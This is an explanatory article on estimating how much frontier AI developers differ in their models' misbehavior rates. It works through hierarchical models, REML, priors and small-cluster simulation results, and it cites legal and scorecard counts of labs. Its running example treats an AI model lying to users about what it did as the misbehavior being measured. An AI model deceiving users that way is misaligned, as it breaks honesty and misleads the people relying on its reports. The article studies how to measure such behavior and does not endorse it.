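# Estimating between-developer variance from only a handful of frontier AI labs

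## The quantity being estimated and why the number of developers limits it

Hierarchical models are statistical models for data that come in groups, such as pupils in schools or AI models from the companies that train them. People who forecast how safely future AI models will behave often pool test results from several companies, and to do that they need to estimate how much the companies differ. Very few companies train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), so they have to make this estimate from a handful of cases.

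Suppose an evaluator has tested four models from each of six developers and recorded the share of test runs in which each model misbehaved, for example by lying to the user about what it had done. These 24 results are much more useful for forecasting how the next model from one of those six developers will behave than for forecasting the behavior of a model from a seventh developer that has released nothing yet.

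### Two levels of variation

The standard model splits each result into three parts:

y_ij = μ + α_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the result for model i of developer j, and μ is the mean of all developers. The developer effect α_j is the difference between developer j's average and μ, and ε_ij is the difference between the model's result and its developer's average. Both α_j and ε_ij are assumed to follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations τ and σ respectively. J is the number of developers, six here, and n is the number of models from each, four here. The between-developer standard deviation, τ, is the quantity that is hard to estimate. Its square, τ², is the between-developer variance.

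Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, sets out the same model with other letters (σ_α for τ, σ_y for σ). Gelman remarks that there is typically enough data to estimate μ and σ, so that any reasonable vague assumption about them will do, and spends the paper on τ. The evaluator's data show why. They contain 18 independent comparisons between models of the same developer, all of which bear on σ, and only five independent comparisons between developers. (With six developers μ is a bit shaky too. If τ and σ both equal 1, its standard error is about 0.46.)

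### Reading τ on the logit scale

Subtracting percentage points from a low rate can make it negative. If the mean rate is 2%, a developer effect of minus three percentage points would give a rate of −1%. Analysts therefore work with the logit, the logarithm of the odds, which for a rate p is ln(p/(1−p)). A rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49 and a logit of −3.89, and a rate of 50% has a logit of zero. Adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For example, adding 0.69 doubles them.

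In a normal distribution, 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so 95% of developers have odds within a factor of exp(1.96τ) of the median developer's odds. That factor is about 2.7 when τ = 0.5, about 7 when τ = 1 and about 50 when τ = 2. If the median developer's models misbehave in 2% of runs, then τ = 0.5 puts 95% of developers between 0.8% and 5%. With τ = 1 the range is 0.3% to 13%. With τ = 2 it is 0.04% to 51%, and the developer's name may well be the most useful single fact for predicting how often a new model misbehaves.

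Each AI model's measured rate of misbehavior has sampling error because tests have a finite number of runs. An AI model with a true rate of 2% will misbehave about ten times in 500 runs, give or take three, which is a standard error of about 0.3 on the logit scale. One with no recorded incidents has no finite logit. Fuller versions of the statistical model therefore treat the count of incidents as binomial and use the equation above to describe each AI model's true logit. With several thousand runs per AI model, the extra error is small enough to leave out of the arithmetic.

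### Partial pooling

Now suppose that one developer's four models average two logits above μ, which is a rate of 13% where the mean is 2%. Some of that gap presumably reflects the developer, and some of it reflects which four models happened to come out. An analyst could take the 13% at face value, or could disregard it and give every developer the overall mean. A hierarchical model does something in between: it pulls the developer's estimate towards μ. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. If μ and σ are known, the estimated developer effect is the observed gap multiplied by a weight:

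w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

If σ = 1 and n = 4, then σ²/n = 0.25. With τ = 0.5, the weight is 0.5, so the estimate moves halfway back to the mean and the developer's typical rate is estimated at 5.3%. With τ = 1, the weight is 0.8 and the estimated rate is 9.2%. With τ = 2, the weight is 0.94 and the estimated rate is 11.8%. The same four models can therefore give an estimate of 5% or 12%, depending on how much developers differ in general. With sixteen models from that developer instead of four, the estimate would range only from about 9% to 13% over the same values of τ.

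Models of this kind have entered AI evaluation fairly recently. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems. Evaluators collect repeated attempts at the same question, questions within subject areas, and answers from several models to the same questions. According to the paper, an analysis that ignores this nesting tends to overstate effects and understate their uncertainty. The institute's announcement of *HiBayES* adds that solving a single agentic task, in which the AI works through many steps with tools, can cost hundreds of dollars, so data sets stay small and each estimate has to draw on data from the others.

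In a worked example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, which is closer to the reasoning rate only because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance instead fell midway between the estimates for the two subject areas. They also list differences between developers, the level that τ describes, among the sources of variation that an evaluation might model.

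### The developers that exist and the population behind them

"How much developers differ" can mean two things. One is the spread among the six developers in the data, which is the standard deviation of six numbers. The other is τ, the spread of the population from which the analyst imagines those six were drawn. Gelman calls these the finite-population and superpopulation standard deviations, and notes that the finite-population one can be estimated more precisely, especially when there are few groups.

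Gelman's own example is an experiment with nine sources of variation, most of them with only four degrees of freedom, which is what five groups provide. Under flat priors, the plot of the superpopulation standard deviations needs an axis running to 100. The plot of the finite-population ones, from the same data and the same priors, fits on an axis running to 8. (A prior is the probability distribution an analyst gives to an unknown before using the data, and a flat one favours no value over another.)

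Suppose an evaluator tests so many models that the six developer effects are known exactly, and they are −1.2, −0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 logits. Their standard deviation is 0.84, yet a conventional 95% interval for τ still runs from about 0.5 to 2.1. On the odds scale, 95% of developers could lie within a factor of three of the median, or within a factor of sixty. Testing more models from the same six developers cannot narrow this interval, because that requires more developers, and hardly any others exist.

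How much this matters depends on whether the forecast is for a developer already in the data or a new one. Suppose again that σ = 1 and n = 4, and that μ is known. For the next model from a developer in the data, the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.06 logits if τ = 0.5 and 1.11 if τ = 2. For a model from a seventh developer, it is 1.12 and 2.24. The value of τ makes almost no difference for a known developer because its effect can be estimated mostly from its own earlier results, which a new developer doesn't have. This assumes that a developer's effect persists from one generation to the next. If a company replaces its training methods or its safety team, its next model may be closer to a fresh draw from the population, and then τ matters for that forecast too.

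The coding and reasoning example shows the same thing, with subject areas in place of developers. Luettgau and colleagues gave the spread between subject areas a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which is half of a bell curve, highest at zero, with 95% of its probability below 0.2 logits. The two estimated success rates are 1.8 logits apart, which alone would suggest a spread of about 1.3. The prior barely changes the two estimates, because each is based on thousands of answers. But if those estimates are taken as exact, the prior lowers the most probable spread to about 0.35. This was harmless because Luettgau and colleagues only wanted to compare the two subject areas. A forecast for a third subject area would have been too narrow.

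The analysis so far assumes that developers are independent draws from one distribution, so before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular developer to be worse than another, or any two to be alike. This assumption may well be false for companies that hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods.

### How many frontier developers there are

The size of J depends on what counts as a frontier developer, and the answer runs from about five to twelve.

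Legal definitions give a low count of developers. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI passed in 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the National Law Review, its heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. That figure is uncertain because Brookings also writes that no current model reaches the computing threshold, in which case the law would cover nobody.

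The set of developers the law covers may also change. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists which companies to cover among the design choices California faces as it implements the law. California's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year. New York may provide a firmer count, since large frontier developers must register there by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

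Safety scorecards include slightly more developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices, covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the institute graded six companies in its first edition, in November 2024, and eight in December 2025.

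The institute chose the companies on that list partly by capability. It started from a public leaderboard of models and considered whether each company was still investing in frontier systems, but it also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on the selection date. A strict capability rule would therefore have given eight companies at most.

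The largest counts of developers come from voluntary commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, identifies twelve companies that have published a policy for handling severe risks from their models. Counting signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments would give twenty, since sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later. But signing is weak evidence that a company is at the frontier, or even that it has a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page lists six signatories that had published no safety framework, including Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

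Only five companies appear both among METR's twelve and among the nine in the safety index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other seven with published policies are Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. An analyst could estimate τ more precisely from all twelve than from five, but the assumption that the developers are interchangeable draws would be harder to believe. Nvidia is mainly a chip maker, and its models may differ from OpenAI's for reasons that have little to do with what separates OpenAI from Anthropic. The τ from all twelve would then describe a broader population than the one a seventh frontier developer is likely to come from.

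## What probability theory allows from five to eight groups

### The best case

In the best case, as in the earlier example, the evaluator knows every developer effect exactly, and τ is uncertain only because there are few developers. The interval for τ then has an exact formula.

Let s be the standard deviation of the J known effects, calculated with J − 1 in the denominator. If the effects are independent normal draws, the ratio

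(J − 1)s² / τ²

follows a chi-square distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of J − 1 squared standard normal draws. (The count is J − 1 because the analyst measures the effects from their own mean, and this uses up one of the J.)

For six developers, the chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom has 95% of its probability between 0.83 and 12.83. So 5s²/τ² lies between those numbers 95% of the time, and solving for τ gives an interval from √(5/12.83) = 0.62 to √(5/0.83) = 2.45 times the observed spread. HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008), a university teaching text, uses the same method of finding an interval for the variance and then taking square roots.

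With five developers, the interval runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the observed spread. With eight, it runs from 0.66 to 2.04. With the twelve companies that have published safety policies, it would run from 0.71 to 1.70, and with thirty developers, from 0.80 to 1.34.

The upper limit is further from the observed spread s than the lower one because a few draws can easily fall close together by chance. With five developers, s is below half of τ in 9% of cases and above twice τ in 0.3%. Similar results from five developers are therefore fairly weak evidence that τ is small.

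An evaluator would need about 32 developers to have a 95% chance that s falls within 25% of τ, and nearly 200 to have the same chance that it falls within 10%.

### Adding noise from a limited number of models

In practice the analyst has only an average over n models for each developer, and the variance of these averages is τ² + σ²/n. If s² now stands for their observed variance, the natural estimate of τ² subtracts the part due to the luck of which models came out:

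τ̂² = s² − σ̂²/n

Here the hats mark estimates. This is the standard analysis-of-variance estimate, and its own sampling variance is approximately

Var(τ̂²) ≈ 2(τ² + σ²/n)² / (J − 1)

The approximation leaves out the error in σ̂, which is small when each developer has several models. Taking the square root and dividing by τ² gives the relative standard error:

√(2/(J − 1)) × (1 + σ²/(nτ²))

Adding models per developer, or adding test questions to reduce sampling error, shrinks the second factor towards 1 but doesn't change the first. The relative standard error of τ̂² therefore can't fall below the first factor, which is 71% with five developers, √(2/5) or 63% with six, and 53% with eight.

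If τ equals σ, six developers with four models each give a relative standard error of 79%. Eight models each would bring it down to 71%, and a hundred each to 64%. If τ is only half of σ, the three figures are 126%, 95% and 66%, so extra models are worth more when developers differ little. Extra developers are worth more still. With τ equal to σ, 24 models spread over twelve developers, two from each, would give about 65%, roughly what six developers would give with unlimited models. (All these figures are for the variance. In the best case with six developers, the relative standard error of s as an estimate of τ is about 31%.)

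Noise mainly affects the lower limit of the interval. The six exactly known effects in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.84, which gave an interval for τ of 0.5 to 2.1. If those six numbers are instead averages over four models each, with σ known to be 1, the chi-square calculation gives an interval for τ² + 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 and taking square roots gives an interval for τ of 0.16 to 2.0. With three models per developer, the lower limit falls to zero.

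All of this assumes that developer effects are normally distributed. The documentation of *size.ci.sd*, an R function that plans sample sizes for this kind of interval, warns that the interval can be highly inaccurate for non-normal data. This is because outliers make s² less stable. If developer effects followed a two-sided exponential distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal one with the same variance, the floor for six developers would be 95% instead of 63%. Six developers are far too few to tell the two distributions apart.

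### Estimates of exactly zero

The subtraction produces a negative number when the developer averages differ by less than chance variation among models would typically produce on its own. A variance can't be negative, so software usually reports zero. Thompson (1962) complained that negative estimates often limited the usefulness of these methods, and proposed a form of restricted maximum likelihood (REML) that rules them out. REML is now the usual non-Bayesian way to estimate τ. When every developer has the same number of models, it gives the analysis-of-variance estimate, with zero in place of any negative value.

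The probability of a zero follows from the F distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent variance estimates when the true variances are equal:

P(zero) = P(F < 1/(1 + nτ²/σ²))

F has J − 1 and J(n − 1) degrees of freedom, which are 5 and 12 for six developers with three models each. If τ is half of σ, the threshold is 1/1.75 = 0.57, and the estimate is zero 28% of the time. If τ equals σ, the threshold is 0.25, and the estimate is zero 7% of the time. A fourth model from each developer lowers these probabilities to 23% and 4%. With three models each, ordinary maximum likelihood gives zero more often, 36% and 10% of the time, because it does not adjust for having estimated μ.

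If developers do not differ, the analysis-of-variance estimate is zero 54% of the time. A zero is therefore only about twice as probable when there are no differences as when τ is half of σ. This is very weak evidence that developers are identical, but an analyst who uses the zero as a plug-in estimate treats them as if they were.

Suppose σ = 1, each developer has three models, and the mean rate is 2%. One developer's models average one logit above the mean, a rate of 5.3%. With a gap of this size, it is quite possible to estimate τ as zero. The pooling weight is then zero, so partial pooling gives that developer an estimated rate of 2%, the same as everyone else's. If τ is really 0.5, the estimated rate should be 3.0%, and if τ is really 1, it should be 4.1%.

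Estimating τ as zero also makes the analysis look more certain than it is. The standard error of μ is then 0.24 logits, and the 95% interval for the mean rate is 1.3% to 3.1%. With τ = 1, the standard error should be 0.47 and the interval 0.8% to 4.9%. For a model from a new developer, the standard deviation of the forecast is 1.03 logits when it should be 1.49.

Gelman's *Analysis of variance* (2005) argues that such cases are to be expected, because many sources of variation in ordinary experiments are statistically indistinguishable from zero and every useful predictor an analyst adds leaves less variation between groups to explain. An evaluator who adjusts for a model's size, release date and reasoning budget removes some of what made developers differ, and so moves the remaining τ closer to the region where estimates of zero are common. Gelman also warns that setting the variance to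 zero makes the estimates for individual groups falsely precise.

Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, propose a simple fix for problems where τ = 0 is implausible. Their default method in effect multiplies the likelihood by τ before maximizing it. The product is zero at τ = 0, so the estimate is always positive. When the ordinary estimate is zero, theirs is about one standard error above zero, which is still consistent with the data. The adjustment stops mattering when there are very many groups. It removes the worst plug-in error, but an analyst who treats the new estimate as the true τ still ignores the width of the interval.

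### The likelihood of τ at its two ends

A Bayesian analysis keeps the whole range of values for τ. What it needs from the data is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data at each value of τ after averaging over the developer effects and μ. Write v for σ²/n, treat it as known, and let S be the sum of squared differences between the developer averages and their own mean. With a flat prior on μ, the marginal likelihood is

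L(τ) ∝ (τ² + v)^(−(J−1)/2) × exp(−S / (2(τ² + v)))

*On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2011) gives the version for a known mean, which has J in place of J − 1. The function with J − 1 peaks where τ² + v equals S/(J − 1), or at τ² = 0 if that would make τ² negative, so the peak is again the REML estimate.

The table continues the example with a spread of 0.84 and v = 0.25, and gives the likelihood of each τ as a fraction of the highest likelihood. The last column is for thirty hypothetical developers with the same spread.

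| τ | Six developers | Thirty developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 0.68 (peak) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.004 | less than 0.000000000001 |

At the lower end, the formula still gives a positive number when τ = 0, because v remains. However far apart the averages are, luck among the models could in principle have produced the gaps. Gelman, as well as Polson and Scott, therefore point out that data can never exclude a τ of zero. This matters little in practice with thirty developers, but with six, the likelihood at τ = 0 is 14% of its maximum and hardly changes between τ = 0 and τ = 0.1, so the data cannot show whether developers are identical or merely very similar.

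As τ grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the likelihood falls as τ^−(J−1). Once τ is large, each doubling divides the likelihood by 16 with five developers, by 32 with six and by 128 with eight. By comparison, when a normal curve has fallen to 1% of its peak, doubling the distance from the peak divides it by a further million. Additional models reduce v, which sharpens the lower end of the likelihood, but the exponent depends only on J.

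### Which flat priors give a valid posterior

An analyst who wants the estimate to depend only on the data may try a flat prior. A flat prior on an unbounded range is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and it is a valid probability distribution only if the area under that product is finite. With a flat prior, this depends on how the likelihood behaves at the two ends of the range.

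A flat prior on τ needs at least three developers for the area under the posterior to be finite. The likelihood is finite near zero, so the lower end contributes a finite area. In the upper tail, the likelihood falls off as τ^−(J−1), where J is the number of developers, and the area under that curve is finite only if J − 1 is greater than 1. With two developers, the posterior puts all its weight on infinitely large τ, so there is no pooling. Gelman finds this awkward because it fixes the amount of pooling before anyone has looked at the data.

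A flat prior on τ² is the same as a prior density on τ proportional to τ, because equal steps in τ² are ever smaller steps in τ as τ grows. The posterior's tail then becomes proportional to τ^−(J−2), so a valid posterior needs at least four developers.

A prior that is flat on log τ gives every doubling of τ equal weight, so its density is proportional to 1/τ. The upper tail causes no problem. Near zero, however, the likelihood is roughly constant and the area under 1/τ is infinite, so if the data contain noise, the posterior is improper for any number of developers.

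Cutting off the range of τ just above zero produces a valid posterior, but as Gelman notes, it depends heavily on where the cut is. In the six-developer example, the probability that τ is below 0.1 is 18% with a cut at τ = 0.01 and 52% with a cut at one millionth, and the data give no reason to prefer either cut.

A flat prior on log τ works only when the effects are known exactly, because v is then zero and the likelihood vanishes as τ approaches zero. In that case it reproduces the chi-square interval exactly. The other two flat priors give the same kind of interval with one or two fewer degrees of freedom, so all three can be compared in this best case. The intervals below are 95% posterior intervals for τ, as multiples of the observed spread.

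| Developers | Flat on log τ | Flat on τ | Flat on τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.65 to 4.31 | 0.74 to 8.89 |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.45 | 0.67 to 3.21 | 0.73 to 4.81 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.04 | 0.70 to 2.38 | 0.74 to 2.90 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.81 to 1.38 | 0.82 to 1.41 |

The choice of prior hardly matters with thirty developers, but it matters a great deal with six. For six developers with an observed spread of 0.84 logits, the upper limit for τ is 2.1, 2.7 or 4.0 under three priors that an analyst could reasonably call uninformative. The data are the same in each case and have no measurement error. If τ is 2.1, 95% of developers have odds of misbehavior within a factor of about 60 of the median. If τ is 4.0, that factor is over 2,000.

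A valid posterior can still estimate τ poorly. Gelman expects a flat prior on τ to overestimate τ when there are only four or five groups, and *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) reports that very diffuse priors occasionally produced aberrantly large variance estimates in small samples. The number of groups also affects forecasts for a new developer, because the forecast variance includes the posterior average of τ². Under a flat prior on τ, that average is infinite with four developers and finite with five.

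Predictors that describe developers raise the requirement further. If the analyst adds one variable for whether a company releases its model weights and another for which of two countries it is based in, each uses up a degree of freedom. The tail then falls as τ^−(J−3) instead of τ^−(J−1), and a flat prior on τ needs five developers instead of three. With three such variables, an analyst with five developers has no valid posterior, but may not notice because the sampling programs that fit these models can still return ordinary-looking numbers. Exact conditions for a valid posterior exist for more complicated normal models. *On the propriety of the posterior of hierarchical linear mixed models* (2014) credits them to a 1996 paper by Hobert and Casella.

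### A separate trend for each developer

A forecaster usually wants to know whether models are getting safer from one generation to the next, and some developers may be improving faster than others. The model then needs a slope for each developer:

y_ij = μ + βt_ij + α_j + γ_j t_ij + ε_ij

Here t_ij is the generation of model i from developer j, counted from the middle of the data, and β is the average trend. The new term γ_j is the difference between developer j's trend and the average. These differences have a standard deviation, τ_γ, and a correlation ρ with the developer effects. If ρ is negative, for instance, the developers with the worst records tend to be improving fastest. The analyst now has to estimate three quantities, τ, τ_γ and ρ, from the same five to eight developers.

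Slopes are also noisier than averages. With four generations per developer and σ = 1, the standard error of each developer's slope is 0.45 logits per generation. Suppose the true trends differ with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a developer one standard deviation above average, the odds of misbehavior then grow by 35% per generation relative to the average trend. Noise contributes more than twice as much variance to the estimated slopes as the real differences do. With six developers, the relative standard error of the estimate of τ_γ² is about 200%, and the estimate is exactly zero 36% of the time.

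Subtracting the noise can also leave an estimated correlation of exactly 1 or −1, which is as implausible as a variance of zero. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015), in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models*, counted how often maximum likelihood gives one or the other in simulated data with five groups, ten observations in each and a true correlation of zero. It did so in 87% of data sets when the two group-level standard deviations were a quarter of the noise, and in 72% when they were equal to it. The rates for REML were slightly lower, at 79% and 64%.

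Bayesian analysts who use flat priors also face a stricter condition when several coefficients vary between developers. The conditions in *Posterior propriety and admissibility of hyperpriors in normal hierarchical models* (2005) imply a minimum of six developers for an intercept and a slope with a flat prior on their variances and covariance, compared with four for a flat prior on τ² alone. So under the narrower counts of frontier developers, this analysis may have no valid answer.

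Even if the analyst knew all six intercepts and slopes exactly, an observed correlation of zero between them would give ρ a 95% interval from −0.81 to 0.81. This uncertainty matters because ρ affects how far apart developers will be in the future. With τ = 0.5 and τ_γ = 0.3, the spread of developers' expected results in the generation after the last one in the data is 0.66 logits if ρ = −0.5, 0.90 if ρ = 0 and 1.09 if ρ = 0.5. Leaving the separate slopes out of the model, as many analysts would sensibly do with so few developers, sets τ_γ to zero, and the forecast then assumes that the spread stays at 0.50.

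## What simulation studies of small numbers of clusters found

Exact formulas cover only simple cases, such as normal data with the same number of models from every developer. For other cases, statisticians run simulations. A researcher picks the true values, say τ = 1 and σ = 1, and simulates 24 results, four models from each of six developers. The researcher applies each method to these results, records its estimate and 95% interval, and repeats the process thousands of times with new simulated results. Bias is the average estimate minus the true value. Coverage is the percentage of intervals that contain the true value, and it should be 95%.

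These scores also have sampling error. A coverage rate of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points when estimated from 1,000 simulated data sets and 1.5 points when estimated from 200.

Most of this literature is about clusters such as schools, countries or field sites. Five clusters can be plenty for estimating an overall mean or slope, while thirty can be too few for estimating τ, so authors who seem to disagree about how many clusters are enough can both be right.

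### The overall mean and slopes

Having few clusters doesn't bias the overall mean or the slopes. Browne and Draper (2006), in *A comparison of Bayesian and likelihood-based methods for fitting multilevel models*, found negligible bias in the mean with as few as six schools. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, simulated tree heights at three, five or ten sites, with 30, 60 or 120 trees in total and 10,000 data sets for each combination. The estimated effects of sunlight and of carnivores on height were close to their true values throughout. *Evaluating tests for cluster-randomized trials with few clusters* (2022) reports that, in simulated trials that assign whole clusters to a treatment, the bias in the estimated treatment effect was below 0.01 in most scenarios.

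Theory predicts this for normal data. A wrong value of τ changes how much weight each developer gets in the average, but a developer is as likely to be above μ as below it, so the errors cancel over many data sets, though not necessarily in the one an evaluator has.

Leaving the clusters out of the model is much worse than having few of them. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated about 200 plants on each of two to eight mountains, where the effect of temperature on height differed between mountains. When the true average effect was zero, a test at the 5% level that ignored the mountains gave a false positive about 20% of the time if the effect varied little between mountains, and 80% of the time if it varied more. An evaluator who fits one safety trend to models from six developers, and ignores who made them, risks the same kind of false positive.

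### The standard error and three ways to repair it

With few clusters, the usual standard error of the mean is too small, and so is the margin of error calculated from it. Three standard corrections address different parts of this problem.

REML corrects the estimate of τ² that goes into the standard error. Ordinary maximum likelihood measures the developers' squared distances from their own average, which add up to less than their squared distances from the true μ would, because the average is calculated from the same data. REML uses only the J − 1 independent differences between developers, which don't depend on μ. In the running example, the squared distances of the six averages from their mean add up to 3.54. Maximum likelihood divides this by six and REML by five. Subtracting 0.25 for noise and taking the square root gives an estimate of τ of 0.58 for maximum likelihood and 0.68 for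 REML.

If a model of six developers includes two developer-level variables, only three of the five independent differences between developers remain for estimating the variance. Maximum likelihood still divides by six instead of three, which halves the estimate before noise is subtracted.

The Kenward–Roger correction accounts for error in τ̂. If developers have different numbers of models, their weights in the average depend on τ̂, so an error in τ̂ makes the mean less accurate than the usual formula implies. The correction enlarges the standard error to allow for this. It then replaces the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from a t distribution, whose degrees of freedom depend on how uncertain the standard error is. The simpler Satterthwaite method makes only this second change. With six developers and equal numbers of models, there are five degrees of freedom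 and the multiplier is 2.57. If the mean rate is 2% and the developer averages have a standard deviation of 0.84 logits, the 95% interval for the mean rate widens from 1.0–3.8% to 0.8–4.7%.

The Hartung–Knapp adjustment does a similar job in meta-analysis, the pooling of results from separate studies, where the clusters are the studies. The usual squared standard error there is 1/Σw_j, with weights w_j = 1/(τ̂² + v_j), where v_j is the noise variance of average j. The adjustment replaces it with

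SE² = Σ w_j (ȳ_j − μ̂)² / ((J − 1) Σ w_j)

and takes the multiplier from a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. Here ȳ_j is the average for study or developer j. If every v_j is the same, the weights cancel, and the formula becomes s²/J, where s is the standard deviation of the averages. So τ̂ drops out entirely.

When the averages happen to be very close together, the estimate of τ is zero and the adjusted standard error is smaller than the usual one, so some analysts use whichever is larger. With two developers, the multiplier is 12.7. If their averages are one logit apart and centre on 2%, the interval for the mean rate has the right coverage but is too wide to be useful, running from 0.004% to 92%.

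The table gives the exact coverage of nominal 95% intervals with five developers, showing how much REML and the t distribution each contribute. It assumes each developer has enough models to make noise negligible. The last column is for the effect of a company trait, such as whether the developer releases its model weights.

| Method | Overall mean | Effect of a company trait |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, multiplier 1.96 | 85% | 77% |
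| REML, multiplier 1.96 | 88% | 86% |
| Maximum likelihood, t distribution | 93% | 91% |
| REML, t distribution | 95% | 95% |

In Browne and Draper's simulations, 95% intervals for the mean that used 1.96 standard errors had coverage below 95% with six and twelve schools, even with REML. Their Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage in every design, because averaging over possible values of τ has much the same effect as using a t distribution. Baldwin, Bauer and colleagues simulated trials in which only some participants belong to clusters, for instance when the treated patients meet in therapy groups and the others don't. Multilevel models kept the false-positive rate at its nominal level as long as the degrees of freedom were appropriate.

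None of the three repairs adds information about τ, so an evaluator who applied all three would still have the same wide interval for it. REML changes a divisor from six to five, and the analyst knows both numbers before seeing any data. Kenward–Roger widens the interval for μ to account for the uncertainty in τ but doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Hartung–Knapp avoids the problem by using a standard error that doesn't need τ.

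### The estimate of τ

The most detailed results on τ with very few clusters come from Browne and Draper, who based their simulations on mathematics scores in London primary schools. They used 6, 12, 24 or 48 schools with an average of 18 pupils each, set the true τ² to 10 and the true σ² to 40, and simulated 1,000 data sets per design. The table gives their results for schools of equal size. The estimates in the two Bayesian rows are posterior medians.

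| Method | Average error in τ², 6 schools | Coverage of 95% interval, 6 schools | Average interval length, 6 schools | Average interval length, 48 schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −20% | 73% | 23 | 10 |
| REML | 0% | 80% | 27 | 10 |
| Bayesian, inverse-gamma prior | −1% | 89% | 58 | 11 |
| Bayesian, flat prior on τ² | +133% | 91% | 273 | 12 |

(The inverse-gamma prior here has both its parameters set to 0.001, which makes it nearly flat on log τ except very close to zero.)

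REML's estimate is correct on average, but its interval misses the true value one time in five. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which ignores the skew in the uncertainty. In the best case, where the six effects are known exactly, the interval runs from below zero to 2.24 times s². It contains the true τ² 82% of the time, close to the simulated 80%. When it misses, the whole interval is below the true value, so an evaluator would conclude that developers are more alike than they are.

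Browne and Draper tried several other ways of computing an interval from REML output. One based on logarithms had 99% coverage, but it doesn't exist when the estimate is zero and is very wide when the estimate is close to zero. Another, which transforms the ratio of the two variances, had 89% coverage, but its lower limit was negative in 27% of data sets. They also constructed an idealized interval using knowledge of the sampling distribution that no analyst with a single data set would have. Its coverage was 94%, but its average length was 112, about four times that of the usual REML interval, so an interval with accurate coverage has to be very wide.

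The choice of posterior summary also mattered a lot with six schools. Under the inverse-gamma prior, the posterior mean was 51% too high on average, and the mode, the posterior's highest point, was 32% too low. Under the flat prior on τ², the mean was 450% too high. These errors are about the size expected in theory. If the effects are known exactly, the posterior mean of τ² is 1.67 times s² under a flat prior on log τ and five times s² under a flat prior on τ².

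The choice of posterior summary may explain some apparent contradictions in the literature. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* reports that McNeish and Stapleton studied 8 to 14 clusters and found that default inverse-gamma priors biased variance estimates downwards. Browne and Draper's results for such a prior with six schools can indicate upward or downward bias, depending on the summary used.

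Gomes reports that REML underestimated the variance between sites on average, and by more when there were fewer sites. This is hard to reconcile with Browne and Draper's results or with theory. Gomes may have averaged standard deviations, whose true value was also 1 because the true variance was set to 1. The square root of an unbiased variance estimate is too low on average, by 11% with three groups and 6% with five. More than half of the variance estimates themselves are also too low, because a few very high ones pull up the average. With six exactly known effects, the sample variance s² is below the true variance τ² in 58% of data sets.

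Discarding estimates of exactly zero causes a different bias. Oberpriller and colleagues found a spike of zero estimates that shrank as the number of mountains grew. When they removed those data sets, the remaining estimates were too high on average. With six developers, three models each, and τ half of σ, the estimate was zero 28% of the time. If σ is known to be 1, the true τ² is 0.25, and the estimates average 0.28 with the zeros included and 0.39 without them. An evaluator who publishes an estimate of τ only when it is positive will therefore tend to exaggerate how much developers differ.

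More clusters don't always prevent zero estimates or poor coverage if the differences between clusters are small. In Browne and Draper's hardest setting, with 48 schools, τ² was 1 and σ² was 80. REML estimated τ² as zero 19% of the time, and its interval had 80% coverage, the same as with six schools in the easier setting.

Informative priors can do better, but the gain depends on the priors being right. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors* tests priors that peak exactly at the true variance, which is a best case because a real analyst doesn't know that value. It uses 10, 30 or 100 clusters, with 200 data sets per setting. A supposedly weak inverse-gamma prior, with both parameters at 0.01, did almost as well because the true variances were close to 1, where that prior happened to work well. In a small follow-up of 20 data sets with variances of 10,000, the weak prior gave estimates nearly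 19% too low, while those from the tailored prior were centred on the true value.

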